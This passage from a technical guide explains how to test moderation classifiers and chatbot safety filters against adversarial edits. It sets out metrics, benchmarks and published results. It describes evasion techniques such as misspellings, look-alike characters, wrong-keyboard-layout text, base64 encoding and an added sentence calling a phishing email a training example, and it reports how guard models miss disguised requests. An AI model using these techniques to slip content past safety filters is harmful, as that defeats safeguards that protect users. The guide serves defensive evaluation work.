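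"You are all mosers" would still be ambiguous after all three steps. If the platform sends such posts to moderators, it could use each post's average score across a few rewordings to help decide which ones they read first.

Cleaning and retraining both change the scores, so the platform should calibrate the blocking threshold last.

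## Testing the classifier under attack

Calibrating the threshold gives a platform a good estimate of how many benign posts it will wrongly block, but not of how many harmful posts people could still get past the filter. To measure that, the platform needs testers who try to evade the filter as a determined author would.

### A test protocol

The platform should set the test's rules before anyone sees a result, because changing them later can make the classifier look better than it is.

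1. Fix the edit budget: which kinds of edit testers may make to a text, and how many.
2. Fix the query limit, which is the number of versions of one text that testers may submit. Decide whether they see the filter's scores or only its decisions.
3. Freeze the complete filter, including the classifier, cleaning rules, edit set, search method and threshold. The threshold should come from calibration on benign posts that play no other part in the test.
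4. Collect new harmful and benign texts, and have people label them.
5. Run the filter on the unedited texts.
6. Have testers edit the harmful texts to evade the filter, and add typing errors to the benign ones. People who don't know the filter's decisions then check whether each edited text still fits its label.
7. Record the filter's decisions on the edited texts, and report the four groups separately.

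| Group | Example | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Clean harmful | "you are all losers" | Recall when nobody tries to evade the filter |
| Edited harmful | "you are all lozers" | Recall under attack |
| Clean benign | "you are all movers" | Wrongful-block rate |
| Edited benign | "you are all mosers", meaning "movers" | Wrongful-block rate for posts with typing errors |

The edited benign texts are especially important for testing worst-case scoring, because a typo can bring an innocent post within one edit of an insult, as "mosers" did in the earlier example.

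*TaeBench* (Zhu, Bespalov and colleagues, 2024) presents a large collection of edited toxic texts and extends it with benign texts that attack programs altered until a classifier called them toxic. These altered benign texts show how easily someone could deliberately trigger wrongful blocks, but to estimate how often ordinary users will be wrongly blocked, the platform needs typing errors like those its users make.

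The query limit can change the result as much as the edit budget. *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment* (Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion, 2023) presents BODEGA, a benchmark for attacks on misinformation classifiers. One attack program, BERT-ATTACK, averaged 76 queries on single sentences and 910 on news articles. With a limit of 100, a filter might look much safer on articles only because the attack ran out of attempts. BODEGA records the number of queries but doesn't limit it, partly because attackers who know a classifier's training data can train a copy and query that as often as they like. A platform can report results at several limits to show how protection declines as attackers keep trying.

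Testers should usually have more access to the classifier than a real author of harmful posts would. *From Adversarial Arms Race to Model-centric Evaluation* (Chen, Gao et al., 2023) points out that people testing their own model mostly have full access to it and can use its scores and gradients to test it more rigorously. If testers see only the classifier's decisions, a low attack success rate may mean they had too little information to find its weaknesses.

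### Four measures of robustness

The attack success rate is the share of blocked harmful texts that get through after editing:

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{\text{harmful texts blocked before editing but published after it}}{\text{harmful texts blocked before editing}}.$$

Suppose a filter blocks 900 of 1,000 harmful texts, and testers then get 400 of those 900 through. The attack success rate is 400/900, or 44%. Zhu and colleagues instead divide by all the edited toxic texts in their collection, so their attack success rate equals the miss rate on those texts.

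Robust accuracy is the share of all texts that the filter classifies correctly in every version tried, including the original. For harmful texts, this is the recall under attack:

$$\text{recall under attack} = \text{clean recall} \times (1 - \text{ASR}).$$

In the example, it is $0.90 \times (1 - 0.444) = 0.50$. The 100 texts that the filter missed before the attack count as failures here, although the attack success rate excludes them.

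Averaging over edited versions gives a very different number. Chen and colleagues generated at least 100 versions of each text at each level of editing. The table shows results at the lightest level for a classifier that classified 95.3% of the unedited texts correctly.

| How the program chose the edits | Average share of versions classified correctly | Texts classified correctly in every version |
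|---|---|---|
| By fixed rules, without seeing scores | 90.1% | 35.5% |
| By finding the words that most affected the score | 71.7% | 66.3% |

Most of the rule-based edits had no effect on the label, but for about 60% of the texts, at least one edit turned a correct label into a wrong one. That share is more relevant to an author who can keep trying, while the average across edits is a reasonable guide to accidental typing errors. Targeted edits caused errors more often on average, but in fewer texts, perhaps because they kept changing the same few words. A thorough test therefore uses both kinds of edit.

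Certified accuracy is the share of texts that the filter classifies correctly and provably still would under every allowed edit. With a complete worst-case search, certified recall is the share of harmful texts whose plain score reaches the threshold. A harmful text that the filter blocks only because a neighbouring version scores high doesn't count, since an edit could move the text away from that neighbour. Certified recall can underestimate the true recall under attack, while recall measured by running an attack can overestimate it, because the attack may miss an edit that works.

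The fourth measure, recall at a fixed wrongful-block rate, is the best for comparing filters, as in the earlier comparison of plain and worst-case scores. It should cover both clean and edited harmful texts.

Testers have to repeat the attack whenever the threshold changes. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026), which reproduces an earlier study of hate speech detectors, describes a common procedure in which a program edits each text until a stand-in model no longer classifies it as hate speech. If testers did the same to a filter with a threshold of 0.70, many of the edited texts would score just below 0.70. Reusing those texts to test a threshold of 0.65 would make the filter look more robust than it is, because an author facing the lower threshold would keep editing.

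### When fewer successful attacks mean more wrongful blocks

A filter that blocks every post has an attack success rate of zero. The next table uses the invented platform from the discussion of thresholds, with new figures for edited benign posts. In this example, worst-case scoring is assumed to catch the same harmful posts before and after editing.

| Filter | Attack success rate | Clean harmful caught | Edited harmful caught | Clean benign blocked | Edited benign blocked |
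|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain score | 44% | 90% | 50% | 1% | 1.5% |
| Worst-case score, old threshold | 0% | 90% | 90% | 6% | 9% |
| Worst-case score, recalibrated | 0% | 75% | 75% | 1% | 2% |
| Block everything | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The last three filters have the same attack success rate, although one blocks 1% of clean benign posts and another blocks all of them.

Zhu and colleagues found a real case of this problem when they retrained two toxicity classifiers, DistilBERT and detoxify, on edited texts. The last two columns show errors on edited texts held out of training.

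| Classifier | Edited texts added in training | Toxic texts missed | Benign texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | None | 75.0% | 56.4% |
| DistilBERT | Toxic only | 14.6% | 75.1% |
| DistilBERT | Toxic and benign, balanced | 16.3% | 53.0% |
| detoxify | None | 54.3% | 1.6% |
| detoxify | Toxic only | 23.3% | 23.0% |
| detoxify | Toxic and benign, balanced | 22.9% | 4.0% |

Training on edited toxic texts alone made both classifiers miss far fewer attacks, but they also flagged many more edited benign texts. Adding edited benign texts to the training data removed most or all of that increase in false alarms and barely increased misses. A test on unedited comments would have shown little of these changes, since DistilBERT's AUROC on them only went from 0.964 to 0.963.

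The wrongful-flag rates are far higher than a platform should expect from ordinary typing errors, because attack programs chose the edits to cause false alarms. Detoxify's rates also appear to come from only 126 benign texts, of which it flagged 2, then 29, then 5. Chance is very unlikely to explain the jump from 2 to 29, but where it flagged 5, the true rate could be from about 1% to 9%.

The same study tested several moderation products available at the time. NeMo Guardrails, running on GPT-3.5, missed 8.9% of the edited toxic comments but flagged 60.3% of the edited benign ones. Llama Guard missed 77.2% of the toxic comments and flagged 3.5% of the benign ones. A ranking by attack success rate would put NeMo Guardrails far ahead, even though the two may differ mainly in how readily they flag any comment.

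### Checking that edited texts are still harmful

An edit that makes an insult harmless hasn't evaded the filter, because the edited post should be published. In one of Zhu and colleagues' examples, an attack program changed "incompetent idiots" to "capable geeks" in a complaint about the people running a city. Counting such edits as successful attacks makes a filter look weaker than it is.

In *Adversarial GLUE* (2021), which introduced the benchmark AdvGLUE, human reviewers found roughly half to 70% of the attack-generated examples they saw invalid or ambiguous. This is lower than the best-known figure on this problem, which comes from the same paper. Wang, Xu and colleagues concluded that about 90% of the examples generated by attack programs either changed the meaning or misled human readers. Before the human review, they automatically discarded 60% to 80% of the examples because the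 edits didn't fool other models or changed too many words. Of the rest, they rejected about 30% to 40% because the reviewers disagreed, and another 20% to 30% because the label had changed.

Other estimates vary widely. In Chen and colleagues' study, annotators judged only 20.0% to 31.5% of the examples from three kinds of attack to be valid. In Zhu and colleagues' study, annotators found that 88.5% of a sample of unfiltered examples were still toxic. The studies used different attacks and asked annotators different questions. An edited sentence can change in meaning and still be abusive. For moderation, the relevant question is whether the edited post still breaks the platform's rules.

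Automatic similarity scores can't replace this check. Przybyła and colleagues examined 80 of the edited texts that their own scoring method rated highest, and 14 had changed enough in meaning that the original label might no longer apply. Eight of the 14 were among the 20 rumours in the sample. A similarity rule can also throw out good examples. Chen and colleagues note that it may reject a sentence with typing errors for looking unnatural, although real users write such sentences and readers understand them.

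### What the main benchmarks can show

AdvGLUE contains 4,978 test examples from five general language tasks, such as deciding whether a film review is positive or whether two questions mean the same thing. It covers 14 attack methods, including word replacement, typing errors, rephrasing and examples written by people. None of the tasks involves moderation, so a good score doesn't show that a classifier can recognize a disguised threat.

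TextFooler fooled the models on 95.4% of film reviews, but on only 9.0% after the researchers removed unsuitable examples. The best model they tested still averaged only 60.9 points on AdvGLUE, compared with 92.7 on the unedited tasks. Part of that gap comes from selection, because the researchers kept a program-generated example only if it fooled all three models they used to create these examples.

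These 2021 scores are out of date, but researchers still use the approach. *Decomposed Trust* (2025) tests compressed language models on three tasks from AdvGLUE++, a related collection, and reports how much less accurate they are on the edited texts than on the originals. A platform would have to calculate this drop separately for harmful and benign texts, because a single figure combines missed harmful posts with wrongly blocked benign ones.

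**NoisyHate** is closer to moderation because it consists of toxic comments with disguises that people used online. At a threshold of 0.5, Perspective's accuracy was 0.814 on the clean comments and 0.672 on the edited ones. Since every comment is toxic, accuracy equals recall, and the miss rate rose from 18.6% to 32.8%. A filter that blocked everything would score 1.0, so a platform would need to add its own benign posts to measure wrongful blocks.

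Perspective is about to shut down, but the comments can still supply the edited harmful posts for a new test. The 2025 version of *NoisyHate* also uses them to test how well software restores normal spelling, which would help a platform choose which software to use. *NoisyHate* covers only certain disguises. *Toxicity Detection towards Adaptability to Changing Perturbations* lists separate collections of toxic texts disguised with emoji and with look-alike characters.

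More recent models also miss many disguised posts. *Exploring Multimodal Challenges in Toxic Chinese Detection* (2025) tested nine language models on toxic Chinese texts with eight kinds of edit. OpenAI's o3-mini detected 91.8% of the unedited texts and an average of 70.1% of the edited ones. Its detection rate ranged from 92.1% for text in traditional characters to 48.6% for sound-alike substitutions. An author can choose whichever disguise works best, so a platform should report the detection rate for each kind of edit separately.

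**BODEGA** covers biased news, propaganda, fact-checking and rumours, with about 400 texts for testing each task. Unlike AdvGLUE and NoisyHate, it runs attack programs directly against the classifier under test, which produces new edits for each classifier. It rates each edited text $x'$ of an original $x$ by

$$\text{BODEGA score} = C \times M \times \left(1 - \frac{d(x,x')}{\max(|x|,|x'|)}\right),$$

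where $C$ is 1 if the classifier's decision changed and 0 otherwise, $M$ is an automatic estimate from 0 to 1 of how well the meaning survived, $d$ is the edit distance in characters, and $|x|$ is the length of $x$. If one substitution in a 20-character post changes the decision and $M$ is 0.9, the score is $1 \times 0.9 \times 0.95 = 0.855$. The final result is the average over all texts, and a high one is bad news for the classifier.

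A single score that combines an attack's success rate with how closely its output resembles the original text can be misleading. A program that rephrased whole sentences changed 82% of decisions on biased news but scored 0.00, because its output barely resembled the articles. BERT-ATTACK changed 90% and scored 0.56. The share of decisions changed by edits that people have checked is more useful to a platform, since people writing harmful posts may not mind if their edits look clumsy.

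BODEGA can count any changed decision, or only cases in which the classifier first caught non-credible text and then missed it. A platform testing for evasion needs the second option. The best attack on a BERT rumour classifier scored 0.20 under the first option and 0.39 under the second.

More accurate classifiers weren't reliably more robust. In fact-checking, Google's Gemma model with 7 billion parameters was more accurate than BERT, but the best attack on it scored 27% higher than the best attack on BERT. Such comparisons depend on the attacks available at the time. *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* (2024) obtained the highest BODEGA score in 15 of 16 settings with a newer method, so results from the original attack programs probably understate the classifiers' weaknesses. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to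 Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) still uses the benchmark and includes another task, on COVID-19 misinformation.

### Attacking the worst-case score

An adaptive attack targets the complete defence. Against an ordinary filter, testers look for an edited text with a low plain score. Against worst-case scoring, that isn't enough, because the filter also scores the text's neighbours. The testers need an edited text whose whole edit set scores below the threshold. If $B(x)$ contains the versions of a harmful text $x$ that the edit budget allows, the lowest score they could achieve is

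$$\min_{y \in B(x)} W(y) = \min_{y \in B(x)} \; \max_{x' \in N(y)} s(x'),$$

and the attack can succeed only if this value is below $t$.

*On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) shows why it matters what an attack targets. Attacks aimed at the confidence that language models express in their own answers lowered it more than ready-made edits from AdvGLUE, which weren't designed to affect confidence and lowered it by at most 5%.

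If a defence has several parts, such as cleaning posts, searching over possible edits to them and sending some to moderators, testers should attack the whole sequence. *RedHerring Attack* (2025), for example, considers a system in which one model classifies each text and another checks it for tampering, and assumes that the attacker can see both models' scores.

#### Within the edit budget

When the basic guarantee applies, no attack within the budget can succeed. Testing is still worthwhile because any successful attack within the budget reveals a mistake in the software. For example, the program might skip the last character of each post, or a cleaning rule might change the text in a way that the edit set can't undo. If the search is incomplete, a successful attack may instead mean that the search skipped a version of the post it needed to check.

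Adaptive tests can require a lot of computation. One of the more efficient searches described earlier averaged 364 classifier calls per successful attack. If each call became a complete worst-case search over the 19,197 versions of a 100-character post, the attack would need about 7 million classifier runs per text, which would take almost two hours at 1,000 texts a second. Testers can first use a smaller edit set to find promising candidates and then submit only those to the complete filter.

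#### Just beyond the edit budget

People who write harmful posts don't know how many edits the filter is designed to handle and may make more, so testers should also try one or two beyond that number. Suppose the filter handles one character edit and someone posts "you are all lozerz". The original insult is two edits away, so the search can get only as close as a version such as "you are all loserz". If the classifier gives that version 0.55, below the blocking threshold, and gives every other version less, the filter publishes the post.

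The platform should plot recall against the number of edits. If recall falls from 75% to 70% with one extra edit, the classifier itself probably recognizes many misspellings. If it falls to 30%, the protection depends almost entirely on the search, and authors need only one more edit to defeat it. Testers should also try kinds of edits outside the edit set, such as added words when the filter covers only changed letters.

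People without technical knowledge can test a classifier effectively. *Analyzing the Real Vulnerability of Hate Speech Detection Systems* asked people which words they would disguise in a post. Disguising those words hurt hate speech detectors almost as much as an attack with full access to the model, and much more than disguising words at random. Testing only with random misspellings therefore underestimates what ordinary authors can do.

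### Signs of a faulty test

Several common shortcuts make a filter look more robust than it is, and a few make it look weaker.

- Testers used only fixed edits, or edits made to fool another model. These show some of the filter's weaknesses, but a determined author could find more. *Evasion Attacks* is open about this, describing its fixed edits to spam messages as a controlled check rather than an automated attack.
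- The attack program was weak or unwilling. In *EvoHarmBench*, the success rate against the same moderation model ranged from 12% to 73%, depending on which language model rewrote the posts.
- The attack targeted the plain score, and the testers ran the worst-case search only on the finished texts.
- Nobody checked whether the edited texts were still harmful, or the people who checked them knew what the filter had decided.
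- The developers chose the threshold after seeing the test results. The threshold then suits those particular texts, and new ones will probably produce more errors.
- Versions of the same original appeared in both training and testing, or one set of attack programs made the edits for both. Zhu and colleagues describe their test attacks as unseen, but the training and test examples came from the same 25 attack recipes. The results say little about new kinds of edit.
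- The testers counted attacks that ran out of time as successes for the defence, as in the tests of random deletion.
- The test included only harmful texts that the filter already caught. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* draws its texts from those that all three of its detectors flagged. This is suitable for measuring attack success, but it leaves out the harmful posts that a detector misses without any editing.
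- The sample was too small. If none of 30 attacks succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as about 10%. With 300 failed attacks, the limit is about 1%.
- The report gives no results for benign texts, or gives them at a different threshold from the one used for harmful texts.

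## What studies report on missed harm and wrongful blocks

No published study appears to have applied the maximum rule to social media posts and measured both how many harmful posts it missed and how many benign posts it wrongly blocked. The break-even calculation needs those figures, so a platform would have to measure them on its own posts. Other studies give only indirect evidence, mostly about how often classifiers make each error without worst-case scoring.

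The closest experiments each differ from such a test in an important way. Kumar and colleagues measured both errors for erase-and-check, but on chatbot prompts. ARHOCD classifies social media posts, but it averages the scores. *Improved Text Classification via Test-Time Augmentation* (2022) also averages a classifier's predictions for a comment and one or four edited copies of it. It reports accuracy on toxic and non-toxic comments, which combines the two errors in a single figure.

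*Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) describes a prompt-injection filter that uses a rule close to taking the maximum score across versions of a text. The filter checks four versions for every suspicious pattern: the original, one with look-alike characters and digits converted to ordinary letters, one with repeated characters shortened, and one in lower case. A social network could test such a small set of edits on its own posts with little computation.

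### Errors on ordinary comments

Even when nobody disguises a post, the rates of missed harm and wrongful blocks can be very different. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested a classifier on 4,000 comments from Civil Comments, a public collection of comments from news sites. The classifier missed 120 of the 316 toxic comments (38.0%) and wrongly flagged 118 of the 3,684 others (3.2%). The paper concludes from the similar totals that the model doesn't lean towards either error, but the rates differ widely because so few of the comments were toxic. The missed comments tended to be indirect or rhetorical. Worst-case scoring would probably not help with those, because changing a letter or two wouldn't make them more openly toxic.

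Some language models wrongly flag far more posts. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), human annotators flagged 2.4% of a random sample of posts. Google's Gemma 3 flagged 28.1% or 55.1% of them, depending on the kind of example in its instructions. Even if it caught every post the annotators flagged, it wrongly flagged at least 26% of the benign posts in the first case and 54% in the second. Gemini 3.5 flagged fewer than 6% of the posts with any of the instructions tested. Adding worst-case scoring to Gemma 3 at the same threshold could only increase its false alarms, so a platform should first find a classifier with a low wrongful-block rate on plain scores.

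### Clean and disguised requests

*HiveTraceGuard-Pro* reports some of the most detailed recent figures for missed harm and wrongful blocks. Its filter is a small language model that screens chatbot requests and replies in Russian and English. The filter answers "safe" or "unsafe", and its harm score is the probability of "unsafe", counting only those two answers. It flags a text when the score is above 0.5. The developers trained it on 464,092 examples. Where possible, they paired harmful examples with benign ones on the same subject, and they disguised examples of both kinds.

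They compared 15 filters on Russian requests, before and after software altered the text in eight ways. The table shows six of the filters.

| Filter | Benign wrongly flagged, clean | Benign wrongly flagged, altered | Harmful missed, clean | Harmful missed, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B | 3% | 5% | 8% | 15% |
| YuFeng-XGuard-Reason-8B | 3% | 3% | 10% | 21% |
| HiveTraceGuard-Pro | 2% | 13% | 5% | 13% |
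| PolyGuard-Qwen-Smol | 4% | 8% | 22% | 41% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 2% | 8% | 43% | 38% |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 7% | 24% | 38% | 16% |

Twelve of the 15 filters missed more harmful requests after the alterations. The other three, all versions of Llama Guard, missed fewer but wrongly flagged more benign requests. On altered text, Llama Guard 4 and Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B had almost the same miss rate, but Llama Guard 4 wrongly flagged nearly five times as many benign requests. Strange spelling may raise its harm scores, which would have the same effect as lowering the threshold for altered text.

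Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 0.80 on clean requests to 0.89 on altered ones, even though both error rates got worse. F1 rose because 43% of the altered requests were harmful, compared with 8% of the clean ones. When harmful requests are more common, the same wrongful-block rate reduces precision less.

The clean column also covers 4,234 benign requests, while the altered column covers a different set of 450. Even before alteration, the developers' own filter wrongly flagged 5.3% of the 450, compared with 1.6% of the 4,234. The developers therefore caution that miss rates are easier to compare across conditions than wrongful-block rates. Harder benign requests may also explain part of the other filters' increases.

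#### What a maximum over these alterations would do

The next table shows how the developers' own filter performed on each alteration. The first row uses the 450 benign requests, so its rates can be compared with those below it.

| Alteration | Benign wrongly flagged | Harmful missed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.3% | 4.1% |
| All lower case | 3.3% | 4.6% |
| All capitals | 17.3% | 7.0% |
| Random capitals | 19.3% | 13.6% |
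| Inserted symbols | 8.4% | 9.9% |
| Characters replaced with symbols | 12.7% | 12.2% |
| Russian in Latin letters | 13.1% | 8.1% |
| Wrong keyboard layout | 26.2% | 12.5% |
| Informal rewrite | 10.7% | 30.7% |

Text appears in the wrong keyboard layout when someone types Russian with the keyboard set to English. For example, "привет" ("hello") becomes "ghbdtn".

If a platform scored every request both as written and in the wrong keyboard layout, and used the higher score, it would wrongly block at least 26.2% of benign requests, because the altered versions of that many reach the threshold. Scoring only the original wrongly blocks 5.3%. If the platform used the highest score among the original and all eight alterations, the rate could be between 26.2% and 100%, depending on how often the false alarms occur on the same requests. In return, it would miss at most 4.1% of unaltered harmful requests.

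A well-designed edit set would avoid much of this problem by reversing the disguise instead of applying it. Converting Latin letters back to the Russian letters on the same keys turns "ghbdtn" into "привет" and leaves an ordinary Russian post unchanged. But the conversion would turn English posts into nonsense, which a classifier may wrongly flag, so the platform could use it only when the result contains more dictionary words than the original.

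#### Reducing one error raised the other

The developers tried to make the filter handle altered text better by adding training data in six rounds and changing the training objective once. When it caught more altered harmful requests, it repeatedly flagged more altered benign ones too, and reducing these false alarms made it miss harmful requests again. All the experiments used the same small model size, so a larger model might do better.

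An earlier version of the filter missed 67.5% of harmful requests typed in the wrong keyboard layout. Its training examples used different conversions for a handful of Russian letters than the test did. The developers corrected the mismatch and rebalanced the disguised examples, and the released filter missed 12.5%. Training on one form of a disguise may therefore do little against a slightly different form, which is a good reason to reverse disguises with a simple rule when one exists.

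These figures probably overstate how well the filter would work against people determined to evade it. The developers built the Russian test themselves and used it while improving the filter, and they altered the texts by fixed rules instead of adapting the edits to get past the filter. The wrongful-block rate also varied greatly between kinds of text. The filter wrongly flagged 4.3% of harmless chatbot replies in the main test, but 40 of 71 (56%) in a set held back until the end.

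### Judges that answer questions about a text

*Same Attack, Different Judge* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared JEV, a moderation model from TypeSafe AI, with five general-purpose language models. A developer defines questions in advance, such as whether a message is a jailbreak attempt, and JEV returns a probability for each possible answer rather than writing text. The researchers gave all six models the same questions about 100 harmful and 100 benign chatbot requests. They counted a request as flagged if the rules blocked it, sent it to a reviewer or directed it to a support service.

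| Model | Benign wrongly flagged | Harmful missed | Median time per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| JEV | 27% | 21% | 0.7 seconds |
| GPT-6 Astra | 15% | 21% | 4.6 seconds |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 17% | 19% | 3.9 seconds |
| GLM-5.3 | 12% | 12% | 11.1 seconds |
| GLM-5.2 | 9% | 19% | 8.7 seconds |
| GLM-5.1 | 12% | 11% | 23.9 seconds |

JEV wrongly flagged the largest number of benign requests but didn't catch more of the harmful ones. Each benign request had a harmful counterpart on a similar subject, so the rates of wrongful flags would probably be lower for everyday messages. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (2026) tested JEV on OLID, a collection of tweets, and found that it had much higher recall than the toxicity classifier Detoxify. But a model may have high recall only because it flags more posts overall, including harmless ones.

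#### What worst-case scoring could add

Disguising individual characters rarely worked against JEV. Of the harmful requests it had flagged, JEV missed 9% when letters were replaced with similar-looking digits and none when they were replaced with look-alike letters. It missed 10% when the requests were encoded in base64, a common computer encoding.

Worst-case scoring would therefore help little here. JEV flagged 79 of the 100 harmful requests when they were undisguised, so undoing the digit substitutions would recover only about seven. Replacing the digits before scoring would recover those seven without a search. The basic guarantee doesn't cover the 21 requests that JEV missed even without a disguise.

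Adding a sentence had a much larger effect on some models. When the researchers added one asking only why someone might do the harmful thing, 56% of the requests GPT-6 Astra had flagged got through, compared with 9% for JEV. Worst-case scoring could undo the addition by deleting each sentence in turn, since one of the resulting versions is the original request. But as Li and colleagues point out, letting the longer message through may be correct, because explaining people's motives does little harm. If a platform deleted the sentence, it would be judging a more dangerous request than the one it received.

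Sentence deletion looks more useful for phishing, meaning emails that trick people into revealing passwords or other private information. Llama Guard 3 caught 52% of phishing emails but missed 62% of those when they included a sentence calling the email a training example, so its recall under this attack was about 20%. Deleting each sentence in turn would bring recall back to at least 52%. The platform would need to run the classifier one extra time per sentence and measure how much this increased the wrongful-block rate, which was already 10%.

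#### Random changes in a model's answers

Worst-case scoring can also turn a model's random variation into false alarms. When the five general-purpose models judged the same requests again, they changed between 4.8% and 8.6% of their decisions, while JEV changed 1.0%.

Suppose a model has a 2% chance of flagging a borderline benign post each time it scores the post. If the platform scores 50 harmless versions, and each has the same independent 2% chance of being flagged, it will wrongly block the post 64% of the time. Averaging several answers for each version would reduce the problem but require many more runs. Scoring 50 versions one after another would already take about 35 seconds with JEV and 20 minutes with GLM-5.1, although a platform could run them in parallel.

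#### Escapes with low confidence

JEV also gives a confidence score for each severity rating. In the test with the added sentence about motives, 19 of the 79 flagged requests received a milder decision. Twelve went from a block to human review, and seven got through. All seven had confidence scores below 0.7, so a rule that sends decisions below that threshold to a person would have caught them.

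This differs from what Biswas found for detectors of prompt injections, which scored the attacks they missed as almost certainly harmless. Seven cases are also too few to rely on, because even if none of the seven escapes had a confident score, up to about 35% of such escapes could have one. A platform would also need to know how many benign posts the same rule would send to its moderators.

### Harm that a lower threshold doesn't catch

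*What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss* (Yang, Malloy and colleagues, 2026) examined harmful text that readers recognize partly from its layout. It found that changing the thresholds of commercial filters gave limited protection and could greatly reduce accuracy. The paper associates lower thresholds with more evasion, but when a filter blocks every score at or above the threshold, lowering it leads to less evasion. The result therefore supports only the general point that adjusting the threshold was not enough.

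*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) found a similar limit for reworded requests. The study set the thresholds of four filters so that each wrongly flagged 1% of benign prompts, then tested them on 647 harmful requests, each in three versions from mild to blunt. The filter Qwen3Guard flagged 40% of the mildest versions and 99% of the bluntest. Even at thresholds that wrongly flagged 10% of benign prompts, the filters let through more than a third of the requests that a chatbot refused in blunt wording but answered in milder wording.

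On the invented platform with 990,000 benign posts, raising the share of benign posts blocked from 1% to 10% would increase wrongful blocks from 9,900 to 99,000. Scoring small edits of each post wouldn't solve the problem of reworded requests either, because the blunt version of a request may be many words away.

Achara and Chhabra (2025), in *Watching the AI Watchdogs*, had a language model paraphrase Reddit comments. The OpenAI moderation model they tested, since replaced, then flagged only 35% of the comments it had flagged before. The researchers checked 100 harmful comments after paraphrasing and found that only 16 had become harmless, so the model probably missed harm in most of the comments it stopped flagging.

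### Benign texts that resemble harmful ones

Even plain scores are less reliable for benign texts that are close to harmful ones. *SITO* (2026) tested a commercial safety service on messages about subjects such as bullying and romance scams. The service wrongly flagged 18 of 1,153 benign messages.

| Kind of benign message | Wrongly flagged | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| A minimal edit away from a harmful message | 10 of 171 | 5.8% |
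| Legitimate message on the same topic | 8 of 624 | 1.3% |
| Educational text, account of a past incident or unrelated message | 0 of 358 | 0% |

Similarity to a harmful message seems to matter more here than a sensitive topic. Worst-case scoring could make the effect much larger. If the edit set were wide enough to turn each of the 171 benign messages into its harmful counterpart, the service would flag a benign message whenever it recognized the counterpart. It recognized 88.6% of harmful English messages, so at that rate it would wrongly flag about 150 of the 171. A set of only single-character edits would presumably include far fewer of the counterparts.

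#### Trigger words

*Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) tested several filters on NotInject, a set of harmless prompts containing words common in prompt injections. The table shows how often five of the filters wrongly flagged these prompts.

| Filter | One trigger word | Two trigger words | Three trigger words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 1.8% | 5.3% | 10.6% |
| Qwen3Guard | 0% | 0.9% | 3.5% |
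| WildGuard | 0.9% | 0.9% | 2.7% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0% | 0% | 2.7% |
| LLaDA-Guard | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Each column covers about 113 prompts, so most of these differences are only a few prompts. Granite Guardian shows the clearest increase, from 2 wrongly flagged prompts with one trigger word to 12 with three.

The filters did worse on PHTest, which contains harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a mosquito. WildGuard wrongly flagged 23.0% of them, the largest Qwen3Guard model 19.8%, LLaDA-Guard 12.1% and Llama Guard 4 6.8%. The largest ShieldGemma model wrongly flagged only 2.0%, but it was poor at finding harmful text. Its average F1 score on the other tests was 0.36, compared with 0.85 for LLaDA-Guard.

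#### Why deleting words can cause false alarms

Lek and colleagues also revealed prompts from left to right, a tenth at a time, and scored the text revealed so far at each step. Several filters often went from rating the text low to rating it almost certainly harmful as soon as an alarming phrase appeared. Erase-and-check scores the same kind of partial prompts when it removes words from the end.

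A harmless prompt can therefore get a high harm score once it loses its last words. For example, deleting two words turns "how to kill a mosquito" into "how to kill". Similarly, "never hit a child" can score high without "never".

LLaDA-Guard hides some words in a text and compares how well a language model restores them when told the text is safe versus unsafe. Its scores changed more gradually, so it might cause fewer false alarms in a search that deletes words, but the researchers tested it only on its own.

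### Whose benign posts are blocked

False alarms may affect some groups more than others. Achara and Chhabra compared how often four commercial moderation services flagged comments that mentioned different groups of people. All four had their largest gaps between comments about different sexual orientations. OpenAI's model had the largest gaps overall and Google's had the smallest. But Google's service also flagged a larger share of comments than the others, and a service that flags nearly everything will have only small gaps between groups. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 reduced some gaps and increased others.

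The researchers counted all flagged comments, including toxic ones, so these gaps are not differences in wrongful-block rates. Even a perfect classifier would flag more of the comments about a group that receives more abuse. The researchers partly allowed for this by also comparing comments with similarly positive or negative language.

Wrongful blocks also depend on how people write. The Russian filter in *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* wrongly flagged 5.3% of benign requests in ordinary spelling, 13.1% of the same requests in Latin letters, and 17.3% in capitals. Some people write Russian in Latin letters because they don't have a Russian keyboard.

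The service tested in *SITO* wrongly flagged 4.3% of benign messages written in Ukrainian and 1.3% of those in English, a difference that could be due to chance. The gap was wider for benign messages that were a minimal edit away from a harmful one. The service wrongly flagged 7 of 36 of these in Ukrainian and 3 of 111 in English, and they accounted for all the false alarms on messages originally written in Ukrainian. Worst-case scoring could widen such a gap because it gives more weight to similar harmful messages.

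A platform should therefore measure how much worst-case scoring changes the wrongful-block rate for each language and for posts about each group. It needs at least several hundred benign posts in each language and about each group, because with only 36, one more false alarm would raise the measured rate by almost three percentage points.
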